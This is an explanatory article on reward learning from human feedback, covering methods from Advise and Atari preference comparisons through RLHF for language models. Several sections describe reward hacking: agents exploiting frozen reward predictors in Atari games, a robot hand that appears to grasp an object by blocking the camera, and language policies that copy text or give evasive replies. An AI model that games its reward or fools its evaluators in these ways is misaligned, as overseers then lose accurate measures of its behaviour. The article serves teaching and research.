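A simple example is Advise, a method that Zhang and colleagues describe. It assumes that a trainer labels actions as right or wrong and does so correctly with probability $C$. If an action has received $\Delta$ more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is right is

$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

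Advise uses the labels' known error rate to calculate the probability that an action is right. With labels that are 67% accurate, like those from the brain-signal study, that probability is 67% after one "right" label, 89% when "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by three, and 97% when they lead by five. A predictor trained on the same labels as targets of +1 and −1 would settle near 0.34 for a right action, however many labels it received.

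With a model of the human, designers can also reconcile ratings that seem to contradict each other. In the earlier example, the trainer rated the middle action +3 when the agent was bad and −6 when it was good. A predictor trained on an equal mix of these ratings would learn their average, −1.5. If the designers know that trainers report advantages, they can add back the value of the agent's policy at the time, and then 3 + 1 and −6 + 10 both give 4, the action's actual value.

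For choices among many options, such as the paths of a robot arm, a common model says that people choose an option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta\,\theta\cdot\phi}$. Here $\theta\cdot\phi$ is the value of the option and $\beta$ describes how reliably the person picks good ones. The learning step that makes the observed choice more likely is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\beta\,\big(\phi_{\text{chosen}} - \mathbb{E}[\phi]\big)$$

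where $\mathbb{E}[\phi]$ is the average of the features that the model expected the person to choose. This is again an observation minus a prediction, but what the model predicts is now the person's behaviour. The rule for physical corrections is a rough version in which the robot's planned path stands in for that average.

This approach lets designers correct for known quirks, such as a habit of rating flattering answers too high. But they need evidence other than the ratings to identify such a quirk, and a wrong model of the trainer introduces new errors. If the designers believed that the trainer who gave −6 still thought of the agent as bad, they would add 1 instead of 10 and infer a value of −5. Real trainers can only guess how good an agent is from watching it, and designers can only guess what the trainers have concluded.

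*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, in the worst case, the model of the human must be perfect, because one can construct small biases in human behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

A small bias in someone's choices can cause a large error in the values inferred from them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, someone who values option A 4.6 points more than option B should choose A 99% of the time. If a slight habit, such as taking the first option listed, raises this to 99.99%, the person's behaviour differs from the model by less than one percentage point, but the inferred gap doubles to 9.2 points. At 100%, the inferred gap would grow without limit.

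Their second result is more encouraging. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human, so halving the model's error also halves the limit on the reward error. The main assumption is, roughly, that the probability of the person's behaviour has a single, clearly curved peak as a function of the reward, so that changing the reward always changes the behaviour noticeably. They found support for this in control tasks with simulated and real human data. In the two-option example, the assumption holds well while choices are mixed, where a change from 60% to 61% moves the inferred gap by only 0.04. It fails as choices approach certainty, which is also when response times add the most information about how strongly someone prefers A.

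## Comparisons of video clips, and the exploitation of frozen predictors (2017 to 2022)

The people who trained TAMER agents watched nearly everything their agents did. That is possible when an agent needs 15 minutes of practice, but an agent that learns an Atari game by trial and error may need thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people for feedback on less than 1% of what their simulated robots and Atari agents did, and used a predictor to reward the rest.

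One simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons between short video clips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a person made the comparisons in less than an hour, while the robot practised for about 70 simulated hours. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, so the person saw about 45 minutes of the robot's practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing by hand a formula for a good backflip, but the robot they trained on it flipped less elegantly.

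### Three processes at once

The policy and the predictor are both neural networks, and three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the game or simulation, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts it to increase the sum of the predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from the policy's behaviour. A person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
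3. A training routine refits the predictor to the comparisons collected so far.

These processes run in parallel. The policy keeps training while the person is thinking, and it receives new versions of the predictor as they become available.

The predictor has to give a reward for every moment, but the person only judges whole clips. The system therefore adds up the predicted rewards within each clip and uses the two sums as scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. A clip from the Atari games has 25 steps, so if the predictor gives every step of one clip 0.04 and every step of the other 0, the sums are 1 and 0, and the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 73%. Training on the person's answer then adjusts all the predictions in both clips together. The predictor can't learn from one answer which moment made a clip better, so it has to learn this from many clips that overlap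 in content.

The contractors who gave most of the feedback were told to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. Comparisons also reduce the effect of trainers becoming stricter as an agent improves, because trainers are equally strict about both clips.

Christiano and colleagues tested whether comparisons also work better for training the predictor. They trained one version on the exact total reward of each clip, as a rater with perfect judgement might report it. This worked much worse than comparisons on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size. Neither version was consistently better in the Atari games.

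### Disagreement and random answers

The system trained an *ensemble* of three predictors, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, and used their average as the reward. It also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to show people. It drew ten candidates for every pair it would show, and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. For example, it would favor a pair with predictions of 10%, 50% and 90% over a pair with three predictions of 50%, which don't vary because they all indicate that people would be divided.

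The evidence is weak that asking a person about disagreements uses their time more efficiently than asking about random pairs. In some of the tasks, it made the agents worse. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found no improvement over random pairs and dropped the ensemble, which had also slowed the predictor's updates.

The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, mistakes disappear as the difference between two clips grows, whereas real people sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. If $P$ is the probability that the original formula gives to the person's choice, the adjusted probability is

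$$P' = 0.9P + 0.05$$

so no answer is ever less than 5% likely. The size of the correction changes from $1-P$ to

$$\frac{0.9\,P\,(1-P)}{0.9\,P+0.05}$$

For an evenly balanced pair, this only reduces the correction from 0.5 to 0.45. But for an answer that had a probability of only 1% under the original formula, the correction falls from 0.99 to 0.15, so the predictor learns little from a single very surprising answer, which was probably a mistake.

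### Results with up to 5,500 labels

To run many experiments cheaply, Christiano and colleagues also used *synthetic labels*, where a computer picks the clip with the higher true reward. The agents never saw that reward, and in the Atari games the researchers blacked out the on-screen score.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 labels came close to agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, possibly because the predictor also rewards behaviour that usually comes before success, which gives the policy more to learn from. On most tasks, human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. They were clearly better for Ant, a four-legged robot, because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright.

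The seven Atari games were harder. People provided 5,500 labels per game, and agents trained on these labels often performed about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car, and the agent beat one trained by the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. Each curve for human feedback comes from a single run, so small differences between these curves mean little.

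People needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and that the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. At those prices, collecting even fewer labels would not have saved much.

### Labels only at the start

People labelled clips throughout training, at a falling rate. For Atari, they first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained policy, and the labelling rate had halved after 5 million frames of training. The predictor was trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that labels for new kinds of behaviour had enough influence on it.

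In one experiment the researchers instead collected all the labels at the beginning. The number of labels was the same or nearly the same, and they were synthetic, so they contained no human mistakes. The agents still did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and they played rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots forever.

Leike, Martic and Legg explain in *Learning through human feedback* (2017) that an agent keeps exploring after the feedback stops, so the predictor has to estimate rewards for situations on which it has no feedback, and it may overestimate them. In Pong, the early clips probably also showed many lost points and few won ones, because a beginner misses most balls and rarely scores. A predictor that has learned only that losing a point is bad gives its highest reward to an endless rally, where no point is lost.

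### Nine games and a frozen predictor

Ibarz and colleagues studied this failure more closely in nine Atari games, six of which had appeared in the earlier work. The other three, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, are hard to explore because an agent can wander for a long time without scoring a point. Clips from such an agent all look equally worthless, so comparing them teaches the predictor almost nothing.

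To get past this stage, the researchers first trained the policy to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. They then improved it with 500 comparisons before the main training and 6,300 during it. Shorter schedules used 3,400, 1,700 or 1,133 labels in total. In some runs the system also generated labels automatically, by assuming that a clip of the expert was better than a clip of the early policy. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons without the recordings led to no progress.

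The table gives average scores for the full schedule with synthetic and automatic labels. It also shows the scores of the expert and of agents that started from the same recordings and then trained on the game's own score.

| Game | Trained on labels | Trained on the game's score | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
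| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Q\*bert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Comparisons convey the size of a reward poorly, which contributed to the low score in Seaquest. A clip worth 10 points gets the same label whether it loses to one worth 11 or one worth 100. The Seaquest agent has to bring its submarine to the surface for air, and it earns a large reward for bringing up rescued divers. The labels did not convey how large this reward was, so the agent stayed down and shot at enemies until its air ran out.

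Ibarz and colleagues then froze the predictor from the best run of each game and used it to train a new agent for the same 50 million steps. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although it had a fully trained predictor from the first step. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In the runs they plotted for these games, the agent overoptimised the predicted reward, which kept rising while the score collapsed.

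The researchers found that agents kept exploiting the reward predictor only when it was frozen. While new labels were arriving, the score sometimes fell as the predicted reward rose, particularly when the labels contained mistakes, but it recovered. This is good evidence that fresh labels help in these games. Agents in the other six games coped with a frozen predictor, so freezing doesn't always do harm. The plots show only one run per game.

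### How a loophole opens and closes

Ibarz and colleagues traced some of the exploitation to the predictor assigning rewards to slightly the wrong moment. If a game gives one point for picking up a key, a predictor that assigns 1 to the moment of the pick-up fits every comparison between clips with and without it. A predictor that assigns 0.2 to each of the last five steps, up to and including the pick-up, fits them too, because the sum is still 1.

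The two predictors disagree about an agent that walks back and forth in front of the key without taking it. Over a clip of 25 steps, the agent earns nothing from the accurate predictor and 25 × 0.2 = 5 points from the inaccurate one. If the inaccurate predictor is frozen, a policy trained to maximize its predictions will eventually start pacing. The old labels are consistent with the inaccurate predictor because no earlier agent paced in front of a key.

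With an online predictor, a person eventually compares a pacing clip with one in which the agent takes the key. The predicted sums are 5 for the pacing clip and 1 for the key clip, so the formula gives the key clip only a 1.8% chance of being preferred. The person chooses it anyway, and the error lowers the predictions for the squares in front of the key, which appear far more often in the pacing clip. The assumption that some answers are random slows this down at first by shrinking the correction from 0.98 to about 0.24. After the person chooses the key a few more times, the chance rises to 10% and the correction to 0.58.

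A loophole also has to appear in the policy's behaviour before anyone can label it. If a share $p$ of recent clips shows the agent pacing, a random pair contains exactly one such clip with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 2% when 1% of clips show pacing and 50% when half do. Labels also become rarer during training. Ibarz and colleagues' schedule works out to roughly 50 labels per 100,000 steps near the start and 5 near the end, so a loophole the policy discovers late may go uncorrected for some time.

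Even an online predictor is frozen for short periods. In these experiments it stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time, and labels from people arrived about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps. The risk of exploitation depends on how much the policy can change between two batches of labels. A temporary failure in a game does no harm, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that some mistakes outside simulations are unacceptable even once, such as a robot injuring somebody. To prevent these, a predictor has to be right about behaviour the agent has never tried.

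A later method makes the informative pairs more common. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a hand-written reward formula and learn a correction to it from comparisons. In each round they train a policy on the current reward and compare its behaviour with that of a reference policy. Even if the trained policy does nothing but exploit the reward, the comparisons therefore still include other behaviour that can be preferred to the exploit. On a set of tasks designed to provoke exploitation, the method needed far fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, although the labels were again synthetic.

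### When people misjudge or mislead

New labels close a loophole only if the people giving them can see it. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The predictor was right about what people would prefer, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced this behavior. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped people judge depth.

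People can also mislead an agent while trying to help it. Ibarz and colleagues had contractors label clips in all nine games and compared the results with those from synthetic labels. The human labels worked better in Beamrider, clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, and about as well in most of the others. Between 5% and 10% of the human labels were mistakes, but these did serious damage only in Montezuma's Revenge. The larger problem was that people tried to teach the agent something other than the score. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which didn't lower the score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agents sometimes let a ball drop because the restart gave them an easy hit.

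In the games that are hard to explore, people preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. But these labels created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

The predictor's design may explain this. It receives only the last four images, so it has no record of where the agent has already been. A person prefers to see the agent walk towards an unexplored ladder because the ladder is new, but the predictor can only learn that this part of the screen is valuable. It gives the same reward on the hundredth visit as on the first, so the policy collects the most reward by staying nearby. Further labels may not help, because people are told to judge only what they see in a 1.7-second clip, and a clip from the hundredth visit looks as promising as one from the first.

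People's answers contained a measurement bias, since they reflected hopes for the agent as well as its performance. Recordings of an expert guided exploration more reliably because they showed the agent the whole route.

### Training a new policy on an old predictor

Online labels succeeded in Atari, but the predictors may still have been inaccurate at the end of training. Frozen predictors taken from the most successful agents misled new ones. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They call the policy that trains alongside the predictor the *sampler*, and a new policy that later trains on the frozen predictor the *relearner*. All their labels were synthetic, so they could measure both policies by the true reward.

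Their main experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that has to run forwards. Every predictor received 2,000 comparisons, but the sampler's practice varied from 1 million to 8 million steps. More practice made the samplers better and the relearners worse. This result is unlikely to be an accident of a single run, because there were ten predictors for each amount of practice and five relearners for each predictor.

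McKinney and colleagues suspect that the samplers with the most practice became good too early. Nearly all the clips for comparison then showed fast running, and few showed the transition from stumbling to running. The sampler no longer needed help with that transition, but a relearner does, because it starts by moving at random. If this is right, keeping only the latest labels carries a similar risk. After 5,500 labels, a predictor trained on the last 3,000 no longer learns from any clips of a beginner's play.

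A second experiment shows what can go wrong in places the sampler seldom visits. A wall with a narrow gap divides a 20 × 20 grid into two rooms, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner one. The samplers learned this and mostly stayed there, so the predictor had few labels for the outer room and its predictions there were close to arbitrary. It predicted a higher reward for some outer squares than for any inner square. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero.

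When the researchers averaged five predictors, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Because of the labels, the five make similar predictions about the inner room, but their errors about the outer room differ, so averaging partly cancels them. If the errors are independent and of similar size, averaging reduces their typical size by a factor of √5, to about 45% of a single predictor's. The samplers performed about equally well with one predictor or five, so evaluating only the samplers would not have shown the benefit.

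A predictor can be wrong and still produce good behaviour because many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour in a given environment. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a predictor for a small grid world whose outputs closely matched the true reward, although it had learned a different rule. In an altered world with a second goal, its outputs were badly distorted, but the best policy under them was still good. In another altered world, the predictor would have sent the agent to an object that destroys the goal, and the agent would have earned no true reward.

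This may not matter to someone who only wants a robot that runs, because they can keep the sampler and throw the predictor away. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method can be said to have learned a policy, but not a reward function. The difference matters when developers want to use the same predictor to train a larger model or with a better algorithm. To find out whether that will work, they have to train new policies on the predictor and measure the results by something other than its output.

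It is less clear how common these failures are. In a simpler 10 × 10 grid world, relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and giving the sampler more practice did not significantly harm the relearners. HalfCheetah also has a very simple true reward, based on speed and effort. McKinney and colleagues caution that the failures in Atari may have a different cause, and that ensembles and shorter practice may not help in larger systems.

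## Predicting human preferences over text (2019 to 2022, and practice since)

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI began applying the method from the Atari experiments to *language models*, neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language model first learns to predict the next token in large collections of existing text, which is called *pretraining*. Pretraining makes the model fluent but doesn't teach it which of many fluent answers a reader would want. Training it further against a predictor of human preferences is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and the procedure had taken its standard form by 2022. Developers usually froze the predictor while the policy trained, although frozen predictors had misled agents in several of the Atari games.

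### From comparisons to a trained language model

The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. People read the answers and choose the best one.
3. A training routine fits a predictor to these choices.
4. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the policy to write answers with a high predicted value.

The predictor and the policy both begin as copies of a language model. To make the predictor, developers replace the model's last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next token, with one that outputs a single number for the whole answer. The predictor can already process language, so it only has to learn from the comparisons what people prefer.

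The training routine uses the Bradley-Terry loss to fit people's choices between two answers, with each answer's predicted value $\hat r$ as its score.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) instead asked people to choose the best of four answers, to get more information from each prompt they read. The predicted probability of choosing answer $i$ is then $e^{\hat r_i}/\sum_j e^{\hat r_j}$, where $\hat r_i$ is the answer's predicted value. If one answer has a predicted value of 1 and the other three have 0, the model predicts that people will choose it 48% of the time.

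### The penalty on KL divergence

A policy that only maximised the predicted value could move far from ordinary language, where the predictor has no labels to go by. The fourth step therefore includes a penalty:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\hat r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\rho(y|x)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the collection $D$, $y$ is an answer that the policy $\pi$ generates, and $\rho$ is a frozen copy of the initial policy. The fraction is the answer's current probability divided by its probability under $\rho$. If the answer has become 100 times as likely, the logarithm is 4.6, and with $\beta=0.05$ the formula subtracts 0.23 from the answer's predicted value. The average of this logarithm over the policy's answers is the *KL divergence* between the policy and its starting point. It is measured in nats and is zero when training begins.

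The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi(y|x)\;\propto\;\rho(y|x)\,e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the second answer's predicted value is 1 point higher. The probability of the second answer rises to 23% with $\beta=1$ and to 45% with $\beta=0.5$.

The same formula shows that the penalty protects against mistakes in the predictor, but that this protection fails abruptly when $\beta$ is too small. Suppose a string of nonsense has a starting probability of $e^{-100}$, and the predictor wrongly scores it 4 points above every sensible answer. With $\beta=0.05$ its weight is $e^{80-100}=e^{-20}$, so the best policy almost never writes it. With $\beta=0.03$ its weight is about $e^{33}$, and the best policy writes almost nothing else.

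Ziegler and colleagues also wanted the penalty to keep the policy's answers varied and, in some tasks, coherent and on topic. When they left it out in a test where the reward came from a classifier of positive product reviews, the policy wrote ungrammatical strings of cheerful words, repeating "easily" and "instantly".

### Copied summaries and a reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues started from a version of the language model GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (adjustable weights). In two of their tasks, people chose the most positive or the most vividly descriptive continuation of a book passage. About 5,000 choices per task were enough to train a policy whose text labellers preferred to the original model's in 88% of cases for positive text and 86% for descriptive text.

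The other two tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and news articles, with 60,000 labels each. The policies learned to copy whole sentences from the original, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Labellers still preferred the policies' summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But they preferred the first three sentences of the original to the trained policy's summary for 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

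One explanation is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. But this doesn't explain why copied text beat the human-written summaries so clearly. The researchers suspected that some labellers judged accuracy by looking for copied sentences, which is much faster than checking a paraphrase. If so, the labels contained a measurement bias, which the predictor learned correctly.

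People labelled text from the current policy as training went on, and the researchers refitted the predictor 19 times. This made it hard to supervise the labellers, since a careless person's answers could reach the predictor before anyone noticed. An earlier version had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these drifted as labellers got used to the improving text.

On another occasion, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the policy stayed close to natural language while it searched for the lowest predicted value. The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as very bad, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had finished. More labels would not have helped, because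 the predictor was right about what people disliked, and a more accurate predictor would have made the policy's text worse. Ziegler and colleagues suggested giving every labeller a way to stop the training.

### Batches of labels and closer checks

For their next project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), most of the same team changed how they collected labels. They sent labellers large batches of comparisons, refitted the predictor on all the labels so far, and froze it while a policy trained. They collected about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries and used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters.

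New labellers first completed paid training, in which they learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. They then wrote down what they understood from each summary before seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities that a reader of the post would miss. The researchers drew between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure agreement, and dismissed the people who performed worst. Most batches also included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of the starting model, to check whether the labellers' standards drifted. The results stayed about constant.

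Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had learned only by imitation. The trained policies wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gain. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred summaries from the larger of these policies to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

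The researchers also tested the predictor on pairs of summaries with a known answer. In 97% of cases, the 6.7-billion-parameter version scored the original above a copy that swapped the people's roles. It did worse when people had improved a summary by shortening it. Other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the predictor scored it higher only about 63% to 66% of the time, which is a bias towards length beyond any the labellers had.

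### InstructGPT and weekly retraining

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the procedure from the narrow task of summarization to the requests that customers typed into OpenAI's public interface. They named the resulting models InstructGPT. They hired 40 contractors after a screening test, and the contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, and the contractors then ranked the models' answers to 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained the policy on another 31,000 prompts without labels.

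Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original 175-billion-parameter model. In tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The training initially damaged some other abilities, such as translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reduced this by adding a term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text:

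$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\,[\log \pi(x)]$$

They describe the result as alignment with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers. In a preliminary test, labellers who had supplied no training data liked the models about as much as those who had.

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic returned to collecting fresh labels in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), but at a slower pace than Ziegler's team. Crowdworkers talked to models with 52 billion parameters and chose between two replies at every turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, and in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. For about five weeks, the researchers trained new predictors and policies roughly once a week and had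 the crowdworkers talk to the new policies.

The researchers tested whether fresh labels were better or just more numerous by training two predictors on about the same amount of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons between replies from the starting model. The other learned from about 15,000 of these, 15,000 comparisons between replies that an early predictor had selected as the best of several, and 15,000 between replies from the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second predictor. This is good evidence that labels on better replies are valuable, though the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the weekly labels from that of the labels on selected replies.

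### How much of the error can be removed

Labellers often disagreed, which limits how accurate any predictor of their choices can be.

| Study | Agreement between people | Predictor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues (best of four, so guessing gives 25%) | Labellers: 38% for positive text, 46% for Reddit summaries. Researchers: 62% and 61% | Not reported |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labellers: 72% overall, 71% on the starting model's summaries, 60% on the trained policy's | 70% on the starting model's summaries, 62% on the trained policy's |
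| Ouyang and colleagues | Labellers: 73% | 72%, or 70% for labellers it had no data from |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers and crowdworkers: about 63% | 74% on the starting model's replies, 70% on selected replies, 67% on the weekly policies' |

The figures for Ziegler's labellers come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the same two numbers but describes them as agreement between labellers and the researchers.

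If a share $q$ of labellers would choose answer A, the best prediction is $q$, and its average squared error is $q(1-q)$. Two labellers drawn at random disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$, twice that error. So, if labellers are interchangeable, no predictor can reduce its average squared error below half the disagreement rate. In Stiennon's data the disagreement rate is 28%, which leaves an error of 0.14. A predictor that always gives 50% has an error of 0.25, so learning can remove at most 0.11, or 44%.

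The limit on accuracy is less definite, because it depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If every pair divides labellers 83 to 17, they agree 72% of the time, and a predictor that always picks the majority's choice is right 83% of the time. If labellers are unanimous on 44% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, they also agree 72% of the time, but the best possible predictor is right only 72% of the time. An accuracy of 70% is therefore much closer to the best possible than it sounds, though it still left some room for improvement. On the starting models' summaries, the majority choice of three or more labellers matched another labeller's choice 73% to 74% of the time, a few points more than the predictor did.

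Collecting several labels per pair also makes the reference more reliable. In Stiennon's project, the majority vote of three labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and a single labeller 72%. The team still usually collected one label per pair, to cover more pairs. Removing the labellers who agreed least with others did not improve the predictor.

When labellers' choices differ from what researchers want, collecting more labels cannot fix the difference. Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, although the instructions said that lying isn't helpful. Their predictor agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, probably because it averaged out many people's mistakes.

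Some later results suggest that disagreement was not the only obstacle. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models to predict the preferences in Anthropic's published comparisons. All ten scored below 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best reached 0.84 after the researchers added four measurements of each reply: length, toxicity, similarity to the prompt, and whether it was a refusal. The original predictors had therefore missed something learnable. Part of it may have been the crowdworkers' preference for replies of a certain length, in which case a smaller prediction error doesn't mean a better measure of quality.

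Comparisons also become harder as the policy improves, because both answers are good. In the table, agreement and accuracy are both lower when the answers come from a trained policy. Labels on these answers are noisier, but Bai's experiment with equal amounts of data indicates that they are more useful than labels on easy comparisons.

### Why a frozen predictor was good enough

The KL penalty is the obvious difference from the Atari experiments. Stiennon and colleagues tested its effect by training policies against one of their earlier predictors with different values of $\beta$. The summaries improved under a strong penalty, but under weaker ones they got worse while the predicted value kept rising, and eventually higher predictions correlated with lower human preference. The project's final policies stayed within 14 to 18 nats of their starting points, whereas the published examples of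 overoptimised summaries came from a policy about 250 nats away. A frozen predictor was therefore no safer in principle than in the games, but the researchers stopped training before the policy had moved too far.

Limiting training can also stop a policy before it goes too far. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's strength to 0.001, and their policies usually stayed below 100 nats of KL divergence, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the predicted value. A gap of 0.1 changes a predicted preference from 50% to only 52.5%. They remarked that the penalty might be "wholly unnecessary", and their policies still improved, so limited training must have been the main safeguard. KL divergence is also an imperfect measure of the danger. Stiennon's team compared their policies with a simpler method that writes many summaries and keeps the one with the highest predicted value.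 At the same average prediction, people judged the two methods' summaries to be about equally good, although the trained policies had a higher KL divergence.

A policy can train for longer against a larger predictor before the predictor's scores become unreliable. Bai and colleagues divided their comparisons into two halves and fitted a predictor to each. They trained policies against one predictor and checked its scores against the other's. With 52-billion-parameter predictors, the scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. Smaller predictors were less robust. This check would miss any mistake the two predictors share. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because Ouyang's team trained a 175-billion-parameter policy without using any predictor larger than 6 billion parameters.

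Policies could exploit even a 52-billion-parameter predictor. Early in Bai's project, many policies recommended therapy in response to any sign of displeasure. The crowdworkers in the harmlessness task had always picked the worse reply, so the labels contained little information about what makes a reply to a sensitive question very good, and an evasive reply was enough for a high score.

Pretraining probably matters more because of where it starts the policy than because of the size of the predictor. In the experiments by McKinney's team, new policies began by moving at random, and the frozen predictor had few labels for that stage. A language policy begins as the model that wrote many of the labelled answers, or a closely related one. This explanation fits the evidence but is untested, because none of the four language projects trained a policy without pretraining for comparison.

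Some of the predictors were also less fixed than they appear. Stiennon's final predictor did not change while the final policy trained, but about 23% of the comparisons it learned from included a summary by a policy trained against an earlier predictor. Errors that a policy exploited in one round could therefore be corrected in the next. In Ouyang's project, most comparisons were of outputs from models trained only by imitation, so such corrections cannot account for all of the success.

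How much fresh labels matter depends on the task. When the goal was positive or descriptive text, Ziegler and colleagues found no difference between online labels and labels collected at the start. For summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with online labels about 65% of the time. The researchers warn that individual runs varied a lot; one policy trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000. If the difference is real, a likely reason is that a predictor can learn to recognise positive text from a few examples, while summaries can be inaccurate in many ways that don't appear in the starting model's answers.

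### Human and AI labels in 2025 and 2026

AI systems can also supply the comparisons. An early example is *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, which used human labels for helpfulness and AI feedback for harmlessness. By 2026 many developers used both sources, but Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his online book on RLHF, that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown. He adds that no open model had been released with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

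Professional labellers still produce comparisons for the most popular models. According to Lambert, a small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers often discard much of the early data while they and the supplier work out the instructions. They want comparisons of answers from the current family of models, which is also why Bai's team retrained every week. People also write prompts and work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. Chat applications collect ratings from their users too, which developers use for training or only to compare models.

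AI judges are most common where human labels are too expensive. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or a predictor someone else trained. Other comparisons need no judge. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. If a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with "g", developers can pair a poem written under that rule with one written without it.

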